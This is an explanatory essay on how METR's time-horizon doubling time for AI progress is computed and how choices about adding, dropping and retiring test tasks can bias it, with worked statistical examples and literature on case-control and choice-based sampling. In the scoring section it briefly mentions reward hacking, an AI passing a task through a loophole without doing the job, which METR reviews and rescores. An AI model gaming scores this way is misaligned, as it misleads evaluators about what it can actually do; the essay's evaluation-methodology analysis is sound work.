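# How adding, dropping and retiring test tasks distorts measured AI progress

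## How AI progress is turned into a doubling time

Researchers measure what AI systems can do by setting them tasks and counting the successes. A benchmark is a published test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule. Since 2025 the best-known summary of such results has been a doubling time, which is how many months it takes for the length of the software tasks that the best AIs can complete to double. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

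The organisation that calculates the doubling time also writes, repairs, discards and replaces the tasks behind it, so its choices may account for part of the measured trend. Somebody has to choose the tasks, because there is no complete register of software work from which to draw them at random, and pointing this out does not accuse anyone of rigging the result. But the choices affect specific steps of the calculation, and one has to know those steps to see their effect.

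AI progress is reported as a doubling time rather than a simpler benchmark score because scores from different tests share no scale and any single test is useful only briefly. A test hard enough to separate the AIs of 2025 gives every AI of 2019 a zero, while a test that suited the AIs of 2019 is now saturated, meaning that the best AIs score near the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. To put GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on one axis, Kwa and colleagues adopted Richard Ngo's earlier proposal to use human time as the unit, meaning the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. An AI's 50% time horizon is the human time of the tasks it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Human time measures only how hard a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

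### From tasks to a success curve

The calculation begins with a task suite, the set of tasks behind one capability estimate. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 were software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another seven were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, a new set of short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, one of the easiest tasks, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Making a tool for replaying stock trades run about 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

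Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in all. Each task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of slow attempts, and because it predicted AI success better. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, they had no successful attempts and estimated the time themselves.

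These times come from newcomers. When METR gave its contractors a few real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The measured length of a task therefore depends on who is hired, but overstating every length by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

Each AI then attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 work and six in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The AI works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read the output. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level, so an AI that gets most of the way through a hard research problem still fails.

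With successes, failures and human times in hand, METR fits a success curve for each AI, which gives the AI's chance of success p on a task of human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Two numbers in it, h and b, belong to the AI, and the fitting procedure (logistic regression) looks for the pair that best matches the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b fixes how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Its meaning is easier to see if one rewrites the curve in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

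p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

With b = 1, doubling the human time halves the odds of success. An AI with a horizon of one hour then has a one in three chance of completing a two-hour task and a one in five chance of completing a four-hour task.

The 80% horizon drops out of the same equation. A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so (h/t)^b must equal 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

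The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b = 1 and a sixteenth when b = 0.5, which gives a flatter curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its b was very close to 1. In a later version of the paper, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so b is between about 0.8 and 1.

The fit also depends on how much each task counts. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks. This is a reasonable compromise between counting tasks and counting families, but a suite with different families would give a different curve even if its tasks had the same human times.

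The curve gives an AI about a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, but tasks that take humans the same time differ enormously in how hard they are for an AI. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The collection a task comes from also seems to matter, since Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at around one minute, where the SWAA tasks stop and the HCAST tasks start.

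The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon. Suppose a suite has ten two-hour tasks, and an AI always solves three of them, never solves another three, and solves each of the other four half the time. Its success rate at two hours is 50%. If two of the three unsolved tasks are then removed, perhaps for a good reason such as a broken scoring program, the success rate rises to 5/8, or 62.5%. A curve with b = 1 that passes through 62.5% at two hours crosses 50% at three hours and twenty minutes, so the measured horizon grows by two thirds even though the AI hasn't changed.

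*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an AI's time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. The success curve is an average over tasks drawn from that distribution, and the horizon is the human time at which the average crosses one half. A repair that brings the test suite closer to the intended distribution therefore improves the estimate, even if the number changes a lot. But we can only judge whether a repair does this if someone has specified the intended distribution.

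### From horizons to a doubling time

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line by least squares, and divides ln 2 by the slope to get the doubling time. For example, if one AI has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released eight months later, has a horizon of 4 hours, the horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months.

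Because the vertical axis is logarithmic, multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If a change to the suite doubles both horizons, from 1 and 4 hours to 2 and 8 hours, the doubling time stays at four months. If it doubles only the later horizon, the growth from 1 hour to 8 hours is three doublings in the same eight months, or about 2.7 months each.

Release dates are used only at this stage. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the dates play no part in fitting the success curves, so the method does not force the horizons onto an exponential. The growth is an empirical finding about these AIs on these tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains. In their reanalysis of a later METR suite with 228 tasks, difficulty for AIs hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon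 to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In the March 2025 result, the horizons ran from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a factor of nearly 1,800, or almost eleven doublings, in six years, so the two end points alone imply a doubling time of roughly 200 days. The line through all the leading AIs gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The 80% horizons gave 213 days. This close agreement is expected if b does not drift with release date, because the 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for early and late AIs, and the two lines are parallel.

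Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to obtain the interval of 171 to 249 days. They redrew task families, tasks and attempts at random from their own data 10,000 times and recalculated the trend each time. The interval shows how much the doubling time might have varied if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. It does not cover tasks of another kind, because every redrawn suite contains only tasks that had already passed METR's selection.

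An unusually easy set of tasks may distort the growth rate less than the horizons themselves, because it raises the horizons of all the AIs together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar difference. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

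But that reanalysis varied the human times and kept the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. Their own suite gave 104 days for AIs released in 2024. They attributed the gap to the human times, which in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates. The annotators underestimated the times for the easiest tasks by more than for the others, which lowered the horizons of the weaker, earlier AIs and made the trend steeper. If they are right, the error did not cancel out, because it varied with task length.

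### Where people choose the tasks

An inclusion rule is any criterion, stated or not, that determines whether a task enters a suite or stays in it. METR's series has had such rules at every stage.

The earliest choices about which tasks to include are made when the suite is designed. A program can score all 170 tasks in METR's 2025 suite, so the suite excludes work that needs a person to judge the result. METR also chose the range of task lengths. It first measured the trend on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, with AIs from 2023 onwards, and found the error bars very wide. It then wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the line back to 2019, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute. METR wrote these tasks without running any AI on them, so that AI results could not influence what it wrote. By contrast, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known benchmarks, kept questions that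 the best AIs of the day got wrong.

METR made further selections after timing people on the tasks. It began with 71 SWAA tasks and dropped the five that more than one person had failed. On HCAST and RE-Bench, it kept every task but discarded the failed attempts, leaving 286 of 558.

Scoring the AIs also involves choices. METR checks each new AI's attempts for reward hacking, in which an AI gets a passing score through a loophole without doing the job, and human reviewers decide which attempts to rescore. Sometimes the tasks themselves need fixing. These checks are good practice, but METR learns of a loophole only when an AI is capable enough to find it, so the faults METR discovers probably depend on which AIs it has tested.

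When a test suite is nearly saturated, its builders can add harder tasks, retire the suite (stop using it), or keep using it and report very wide intervals. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the width of the interval to a nearly saturated suite. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

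Adding tasks to a suite reopens every earlier choice about it. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks (METR, 2026).

### Censoring and truncation

Statisticians call the two ways in which data can lose their extreme values censoring and truncation. In censored data, a case beyond some limit is still included, but its exact value is unknown. Suppose the organisers of a marathon stop the clock at six hours and record everyone still on the course as "over six hours". The average time cannot be calculated from that list, but the exact median can if more than half the runners finished. In truncated data, cases beyond the limit are missing altogether. Someone who measures the fish caught in a wide-meshed net does not even know how many small ones escaped. The average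 length of the catch is higher than the average in the lake, and there is no way to calculate the difference from the catch alone without assuming the shape of the whole distribution of lengths.

Time-horizon data contain both censored and truncated values. If someone gives up on a task after five hours but would eventually have finished it, their completion time is censored, meaning it is known only to exceed five hours. METR drops failed attempts before averaging, which turns the censored time into a truncated one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this biases human times downwards, most of all on the longer tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. An AI that solves every task in the suite has a censored horizon, beyond the range that the tasks can measure.

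Analysts can include a censored value in the calculation as a bound. A truncated value is harder to recover, because they must find the discarded task or assume how AIs would have done on it. This would be fairly easy for the five rejected SWAA tasks, since METR wrote them and knows why it dropped them. The suite also lacks tasks that nobody wrote because no program could score them, and no list of them exists.

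## When the choice of tasks changes the growth rate

A task suite can get every AI's horizon wrong and still give the right doubling time. To see when this happens, write each AI's measured horizon, on the log scale, as a sum:

measured log horizon = true log horizon + selection error

The true horizon is the one the AI would have on the intended distribution of tasks, and the selection error is whatever the choice of tasks adds to it or takes away. The slope of METR's least-squares line is the covariance of log horizon and release date (how far the two rise together) divided by the variance of the dates. Covariances add, so

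measured slope = true slope + Cov(error, date) / Var(date)

The error changes the doubling time only if it rises or falls with release date. An error that is the same for every AI has zero covariance with date, so it moves all the horizons up or down together and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Errors that differ between AIs but are unrelated to date scatter the points more without biasing the slope of the line.

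For example, suppose the true horizon of the best AIs doubles six times in 24 months, or once every 4 months. The suite measures the oldest AI's horizon correctly, but the error grows steadily until the newest AI's measured horizon is twice its true length. The measured horizon then doubles seven times in 24 months, or once every 3.4 months. The result would be the same if the oldest horizon were ten times too long and the newest twenty times too long. METR's revision of its suite in January 2026 had a similarly uneven effect, lowering the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions and raising GPT-5's.

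Errors in the horizons of the oldest and newest AIs change the fitted growth rate most. If five AIs came out six months apart over the same 24 months, with a true doubling time of 4 months, doubling only the newest AI's horizon gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Doubling only the fourth AI's gives 3.75 months, and doubling only the middle one's doesn't change the slope. The suite also has the fewest informative tasks for the newest AI. Which AI is the last on the line depends partly on what METR had time to measure. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent AIs without a horizon.

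The same drift distorts the growth rate less over a longer series. METR's March 2025 trend had a doubling time of seven months, so it covered about ten doublings in six years. A twofold drift over that whole period would have shortened the doubling time by about 9%, compared with 14% in the 24-month example. Claims that progress has sped up usually rest on short, recent stretches of the trend, where task selection can distort the growth rate most.

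METR's analysis contained a drift of this kind until March 2026, though it came from the fitting procedure and not from the tasks. The procedure penalized steep success curves, which made them all slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) reports that this shortened the 50% horizons of weak AIs and lengthened those of strong ones, and that removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A horizon that falls by 20% had been overstated by a factor of 1.25, or about a third of a doubling. If that error built up over the 24 months of the example, a doubling time of 4 months would be measured as 3.8.

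ErnestScribbler suggests another possible distortion, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their completion times would then understate how long the hardest tasks take. Those tasks matter most for measuring recent AIs, so the measured trend would be too slow. Nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

### Selecting tasks by length

If METR randomly dropped half of its tasks longer than four hours, the remaining tasks at any given length would still be a fair sample of tasks of that length, so an AI's expected success rate there would not change. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the chance of success given how long the task takes a human, so the curve does not depend on how many tasks there are at each length. With fewer long tasks, the horizon estimate would be less precise, but there would be no reason to expect it to rise or fall.

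A plain percentage score, by contrast, depends on the mix of task lengths. An AI with a one-hour horizon and a slope b of 1 solves two thirds of 30-minute tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. It scores 43% on a suite with equal numbers of both, but 32% if three quarters of the tasks take four hours. Its horizon is one hour in both cases because the fit accounts for task length.

This is also why one can estimate horizons from scores. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 estimated each AI's horizon from its overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, without using data on which tasks it had solved. With b fixed at 0.7, these estimates reproduced the exponential trend. shash42 suspected that the logistic curve produced the trend almost by itself. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that quite different curves also give an exponential. On this explanation, the trend is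 exponential because the task lengths are roughly evenly spaced on a log scale and the AIs' raw scores improve at a roughly steady rate.

All this assumes that the success curve has the right shape. If it doesn't, the fitted curve can't match the success rates at every task length, and lengths with more tasks influence the fit more, so the choice of lengths does affect the horizon.

The shape is clearly wrong in places. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizons of AIs in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, some by enough to fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of these AIs are from the GPT-4 era, so the error is concentrated in one period of the trend.

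Failures on very easy tasks can raise the 50% horizon measured for the strongest AIs. With b = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the curve gives odds of 720 to 1 that the AI will complete a one-minute task. A failure on that task adds over nine times as much to the loss that the fit minimizes as a failure on a 12-hour task. The fitting procedure therefore flattens the curve to give such failures a higher probability, and a flatter curve tends to cross 50% later. Barry demonstrated this by changing each of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results are strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. No other AI's 50% horizon fell substantially.

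The choice of task lengths seems to have distorted METR's trend very little. Barry also left out all the SWAA tasks, which removed nearly everything under a minute, and the horizons changed by less than 10%. One reader of shash42's post re-estimated the horizons using only tasks close to the 50% crossing, a method that hardly depends on the overall shape of the curve. The trend was similar, though the intervals were wider.

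### Selecting tasks by outcome

Selecting tasks by whether an AI solves them is a different problem, and epidemiologists have worked out the mathematics of it. Almost no one in a random sample of people will develop a rare disease, so a researcher studying one recruits a group of patients (the cases) and a group of healthy people (the controls). Her sample then has a much higher share of patients than the population does. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that she can fit an ordinary logistic regression as if she had followed people forward in time, and still estimate correctly how much each risk factor multiplies the odds of disease. Oversampling patients affects only the intercept, the constant term.

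Economists have the same problem when they sample people by what they chose, for instance by interviewing train passengers to learn who takes the train. Manski and Lerman (1977) addressed it in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*. Hosek (1979) likewise notes in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* that in the logit model, the economists' version of logistic regression, every estimate except the intercept stays consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as the sample grows.

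To apply this to tasks, let each of an AI's successes enter the data with probability s1 and each of its failures with probability s0. Among tasks of length t, the successes that remain are proportional to s1 × p and the failures to s0 × (1 − p). The odds of success in the remaining data are therefore s1/s0 times the true odds, which were (h/t)^b. This factor is the same at every length, so it can be folded into the horizon:

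(s1/s0) × (h/t)^b = (h′/t)^b, with h′ = h × (s1/s0)^(1/b)

The slope b is unaffected, but the horizon is off by a factor of (s1/s0)^(1/b). Epidemiologists can usually tolerate a wrong intercept because the slopes measure the effects of risk factors. But METR publishes time horizons, which depend directly on the intercept.

If half the failures drop out, s1/s0 is 2 and the measured horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/b). This factor is the square root of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is 4^(1/b). If that ratio is 5, the measured horizon is about 2.2 times as long as it should be. If the ratio is 10, it is about 3.2 times as long. The table gives the factor for other shares of failures dropped.

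| Failures dropped | 50% horizon is 4 × the 80% horizon (b = 1) | 5 × (b = 0.86) | 10 × (b = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 4 | 5 | 10 |

If the full data follow a logistic curve, the selected data follow one just as closely, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the error. Comparing the 80% horizon with the 50% horizon does not reveal it either, because both grow by the same factor. The 80% horizon is a weak check in any case. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, points out that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, and that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on the tasks it solves 20% of the time.

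The formula covers only selection on the AI's own outcomes, but builders drop a task for every AI at once, perhaps because one AI failed it. For any other AI, s1 is then the chance that a task survives if that AI solves it, and s0 is the chance that it survives if that AI fails it. Suppose the builders drop half of the tasks that AI B fails, and that B fails 10% of the tasks that AI A solves and 80% of the tasks that A fails. Then 95% of A's successes and 60% of its failures survive, so s1/s0 is about 1.6 for A, compared with 2 for B. If B's failures were independent of A's among tasks of the same length, the ratio for A would be 1 and A's horizon would not change.

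The ratio can also vary with task length. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) shows that the log-odds then shift by a different amount at each length, so the slope may change as well as the horizon.

The case-control result is about single observations, whereas each task brings several attempts. This difference matters less than it seems, because an AI's attempts at the same task mostly have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the AI–task pairs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. Dropping a task that an AI usually fails therefore removes almost only failures.

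### How one rule can bend the trend

Because the exponent in the formula is 1/b, the same inclusion rule lengthens the horizon more for an AI with a shallower success curve. Selection raises the log-odds of success by the same amount at every task length. On a shallow curve, the odds fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the 50% point has to move further to offset this gain than it would on a steep curve. If newer AIs have shallower curves than older ones, an unchanged inclusion rule can therefore produce an error that drifts with date.

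The curves of two recent AIs differ in this way. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which tdo (2025) gives as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of roughly 10. If this ratio climbs from 5 for the oldest AI in the 24-month example to 10 for the newest, in equal steps on the log scale, then a rule that drops half of every AI's failures lengthens the newest AI's horizon by half a doubling more than the oldest's. The trend then shows six and a half doublings, and the measured doubling time is 3.7 months.

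Opus 4.6's curve may not really be so shallow. Barry also fitted the data with a single slope for all AIs, and this method predicted results on left-out task families better than the others he compared. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of prediction. With the shared slope, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 5. If all the AIs truly have the same slope and the analyst fits one slope, a constant rule of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same factor and does not change the doubling time.

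I think the evidence suggests that much of the difference in slopes is noise or the result of occasional slips on easy tasks. That does not fully remove the problem for the horizons METR published with its 2026 suite, because they came from separately fitted slopes. When a fitted curve is too shallow, task selection still tends to move its 50% crossing too far.

A rule for choosing tasks can also affect AIs unequally without being based on outcomes, if it selects for a feature that predicts success among tasks of the same length. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and using only the private ones would have been reasonable, since an AI's developer could have trained on the public ones. When Barry used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

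The drop came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, all of which are public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. Whatever the reason, the same rule applies to every AI but most affects the newest one on the chart, and the doubling time is most sensitive to that AI's result.

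### What bootstrap intervals leave out

Barry considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in each direction, and says that METR's bootstrap intervals already include it. METR has similarly described the intervals as showing how likely an entirely new set of tasks would be to give the same estimate. But the bootstrap resamples only the tasks that METR included, so that description is right only if the new tasks would be selected in the same way as the old ones.

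If an AI solves 50 of 100 two-hour tasks, and half of its failures drop out before anyone analyses the data, its measured success rate rises from 50% to 67% (50 of 75). Resampling those 75 tasks gives an interval of about 56% to 77%, which excludes the true 50%. With ten times as many tasks and the same selection, the interval narrows to between 63% and 70%, so more data make the wrong answer look more certain.

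A wide interval does not protect against selection bias either. It may happen to contain the true value, but its width reflects how much results vary across the included tasks, which may have nothing to do with the missing ones.

Growth is also hard to infer from the intervals of individual AIs. Barry explains that METR runs this bootstrap separately for each AI. Because the AIs attempt the same tasks, part of each interval's width reflects shared error that mostly cancels out of the doubling time, and the separate intervals do not show how large that part is. Two AIs with heavily overlapping intervals may still differ clearly when compared task by task. To get an interval for growth, an analyst has to redraw one common set of tasks for all the AIs and refit the line each time. Even then, any drift in the task selection would remain in every redraw.

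### Correcting for selection

If we know how likely each result was to enter the data, we can weight it by one over that probability. In the example with 75 tasks, each failure had a one in two chance of staying, so it counts twice. The 25 remaining failures then count as 50, which brings the success rate back to 50%. Manski and Lerman's method does the same thing with shares, weighting each observation by its outcome's share of the population divided by that outcome's share of the sample. Failures make up half of the population and a third of the sample, so each failure gets a weight of 1.5 and each success gets 0.75, which again makes a failure count twice as much as a success.

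*Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package choicer, lists the requirements for these weights. The population shares must be correct, the cases within each outcome group must be a fair draw from that group, every kind of case must have some chance of appearing, and the model of choice must hold. An economist who oversampled train passengers can look up the true share of train travel in a transport survey. For AI tasks, the corresponding share is the AI's success rate on the intended distribution of tasks, which is roughly what the evaluation is meant to measure. The selection probabilities therefore have to come from the builders' records of which tasks they considered, which they rejected and why.

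METR's existing weights reduce the influence of large task families, but they do not compensate for missing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian treat the weights as a choice of what to estimate. Weighting tasks equally describes a task drawn at random, weighting families equally describes a task from a family drawn at random, and METR's weights fall between the two. An inclusion probability has no meaning until this choice is made. The choice seems to matter little for METR's present suite, since Barry found that removing the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

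Dividing the measured horizon by (s1/s0)^(1/b) works just as well as using weights if the success curve has the right shape, but it can fail badly otherwise. Fithian and Hastie illustrate the problem with an invented disease. A tenth of the population has a family history of it, and half eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression allows only one effect for everyone. Oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4 when the regression is fitted to the full population, but to more than halve them when it is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

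Adjusting the intercept cannot repair that, because the selection has changed which people dominate the fit. Weighting each task by the inverse of its chance of inclusion avoids the problem, because on average it restores the balance of the full population and therefore the fit. But these weights add noise. A task that had a 5% chance of inclusion counts twenty times, so one lucky success on it can move the horizon a long way.

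The other general remedy keeps the data as they are and puts the selection into the statistical model. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given model, and fitting usually means finding the parameters that make it as large as possible. If the data passed through a filter, the analyst should ask how probable each result was given that it got through. For the simple rule with s1 and s0, the chance that a result in the data is a success is

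s1 × p / (s1 × p + s0 × (1 − p))

and one fits this expression in place of p. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, proved for samples selected by choice that an estimator closely related to this kind of likelihood is consistent.

Economists developed two well-known versions for harder cases. In 1958, James Tobin studied household spending on durable goods, where many households spend nothing. His likelihood, which suits censored data, uses the exact amount for households that spend and the probability of spending nothing for the rest. In the 1970s, James Heckman studied wages, which researchers observe only for people who have a job. He jointly modelled whether a person works and what she would earn, and allowed the unmeasured causes of both to be related.

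In principle, Heckman's approach fits rejected tasks fairly well. One equation would describe whether a task enters the suite, and the other whether an AI solves it. But the analyst still needs a list of the rejected tasks and has to assume how the unmeasured causes are distributed. The estimates are also fragile without a factor that affects whether a task gets in but not how hard it is for an AI. A backlog in checking might be such a factor. Many of the tasks that METR added in January 2026 already existed but had not yet passed its quality checks. Their lateness would qualify if they were late only because the reviewers were busy, but not if they were late because difficult tasks take longer to check.

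None of these likelihoods can be used to detect the selection from one AI's surviving results alone. With a logistic curve, the data determine only the combined effect of h and s1/s0. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon in both cases, an AI with a one-hour horizon and no selection produces the same pattern as an AI with a 27-minute horizon and half its failures missing. Telling them apart requires information from outside the suite, such as a log of discarded tasks or, better, a run of the same AIs on those tasks. Work that only a person can judge had no chance of inclusion, so no finite weight can correct for its absence.

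## Choosing tasks that suit AI agents

METR rules out some skilled work as test tasks before any AI attempts it, for practical reasons that apply to almost every test suite for AI agents. For example, METR could not use the work of a manager who spends a month settling a dispute between two engineering teams, even though that work takes a known amount of time. No program can score the settlement, the manager relies on years of knowledge about the company, and both teams would have to take part in every attempt.

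### Criteria for a usable task

The requirement for automatic scoring probably excludes the most work. A program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, so the answer must be in a form it can check. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that this makes tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgements. For example, a test suite can include fixing a bug that makes a test fail, but not deciding whether a feature is worth building.

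The instructions also have to contain everything the task requires, partly for fairness. METR times contractors who have never seen the task before, and they would do badly on anything that depended on knowing a particular company's code. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, writes in METR's note on the limits of time horizons that METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and AIs. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a remote contractor, not an experienced employee.

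This criterion excludes a lot of short work as well as long projects. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, gave email as an example. Most emails take a person far less than an hour, but an AI with a one-hour horizon still can't answer them all, because some replies depend on information it doesn't have. One message was about a possible job, and the AI had no information about whether the recipient wanted it or when he was free to talk. Another followed up on a conversation that the AI had no access to.

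Kwa and colleagues list several other ways their tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves colleagues or competitors, and the test environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it. Few tasks require the AI to ration a limited resource. Few penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks costs more. The suite therefore has few tasks that resemble a negotiation or the repair of a service that customers are using.

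Cost limits the choice of tasks, and long tasks are scarce as a result. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 pointed out that METR's suite had just 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which the horizons of the best AIs moved through in 2025.

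Cost also affects the choice between tasks of the same length. A 32-hour task that runs on one computer is much cheaper to repeat than one that needs a team of people, and it may also suit AIs better. Selecting tasks by cost can therefore bias the horizons.

### How the criteria can change the growth rate

If AIs improved equally fast on the included and excluded work, the criteria would shift the trend up or down without changing its slope. But they may not, because companies can train AIs on any task that a program can score. In this training, a form of reinforcement learning, an AI makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the behaviour behind the successful attempts becomes more likely. Kwa accepts that this is a problem for METR. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which he considers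 hard.

Suppose the best AIs have a one-hour horizon on two kinds of work, one that a program can score and one that needs a human judge. If the horizon doubled every 4 months on the first kind and every 7 months on the second, after 24 months the horizons would be 64 hours and about 11 hours, a sixfold difference.

A suite that contains only the first kind gives a doubling time of 4 months, which is correct for those tasks. If the suite also contains an equal number of tasks of the second kind at every task length, and both kinds have success curves with the same slope b, the combined 50% horizon is the geometric mean of the two horizons. At that length, the AI's chance of success is as far above one half on one kind as it is below one half on the other. The combined horizon grows from 1 hour to about 26 hours, so it doubles every 5.1 months.

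The 80% horizon grows even more slowly. As the AI's performance on the two kinds of work diverges, the combined success curve becomes shallower, and failures on the weaker kind hold down overall reliability. With b = 1, the combined 80% horizon rises from 15 minutes to 5.2 hours, a doubling time of 5.5 months. Neither figure can be calculated from the first kind of work alone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that progress has been uneven in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch AI found no clear speed-up on WeirdML V2, which tests AIs on unusual machine learning problems without external tools. Programs score WeirdML too, so being easy to score was not enough to produce a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests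 that training has neglected this kind of set-up, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

### Witkin's criticism and Kwa's reply

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that METR's tasks are so contrived that they show almost nothing about work in general. The second is that the growth rate is unreliable even for the kind of work in the suite. Kwa's note does not name Witkin, but it covers many of the same objections.

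Kwa concedes a lot on the first claim. He says that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that people cannot hand over every task shorter than an AI's horizon, since some work needs success rates above 98%. METR has no tasks in which the AI works back and forth with a person, so it would be unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's usual feedback. Witkin would abandon the graph, but Kwa still trusts its long-run slope for software and research tasks.

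Witkin's first objection to the slope is that AIs may have seen tasks or their solutions during training, which is called contamination. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten only the tasks were public. Contamination would raise the measured horizons, but it would change the doubling time only if newer AIs benefited more than older ones. When Barry used only the private tasks, most horizons barely changed, but the newest AI's fell sharply. That drop is a concern for the end of the trend, but it does not explain six years of growth.

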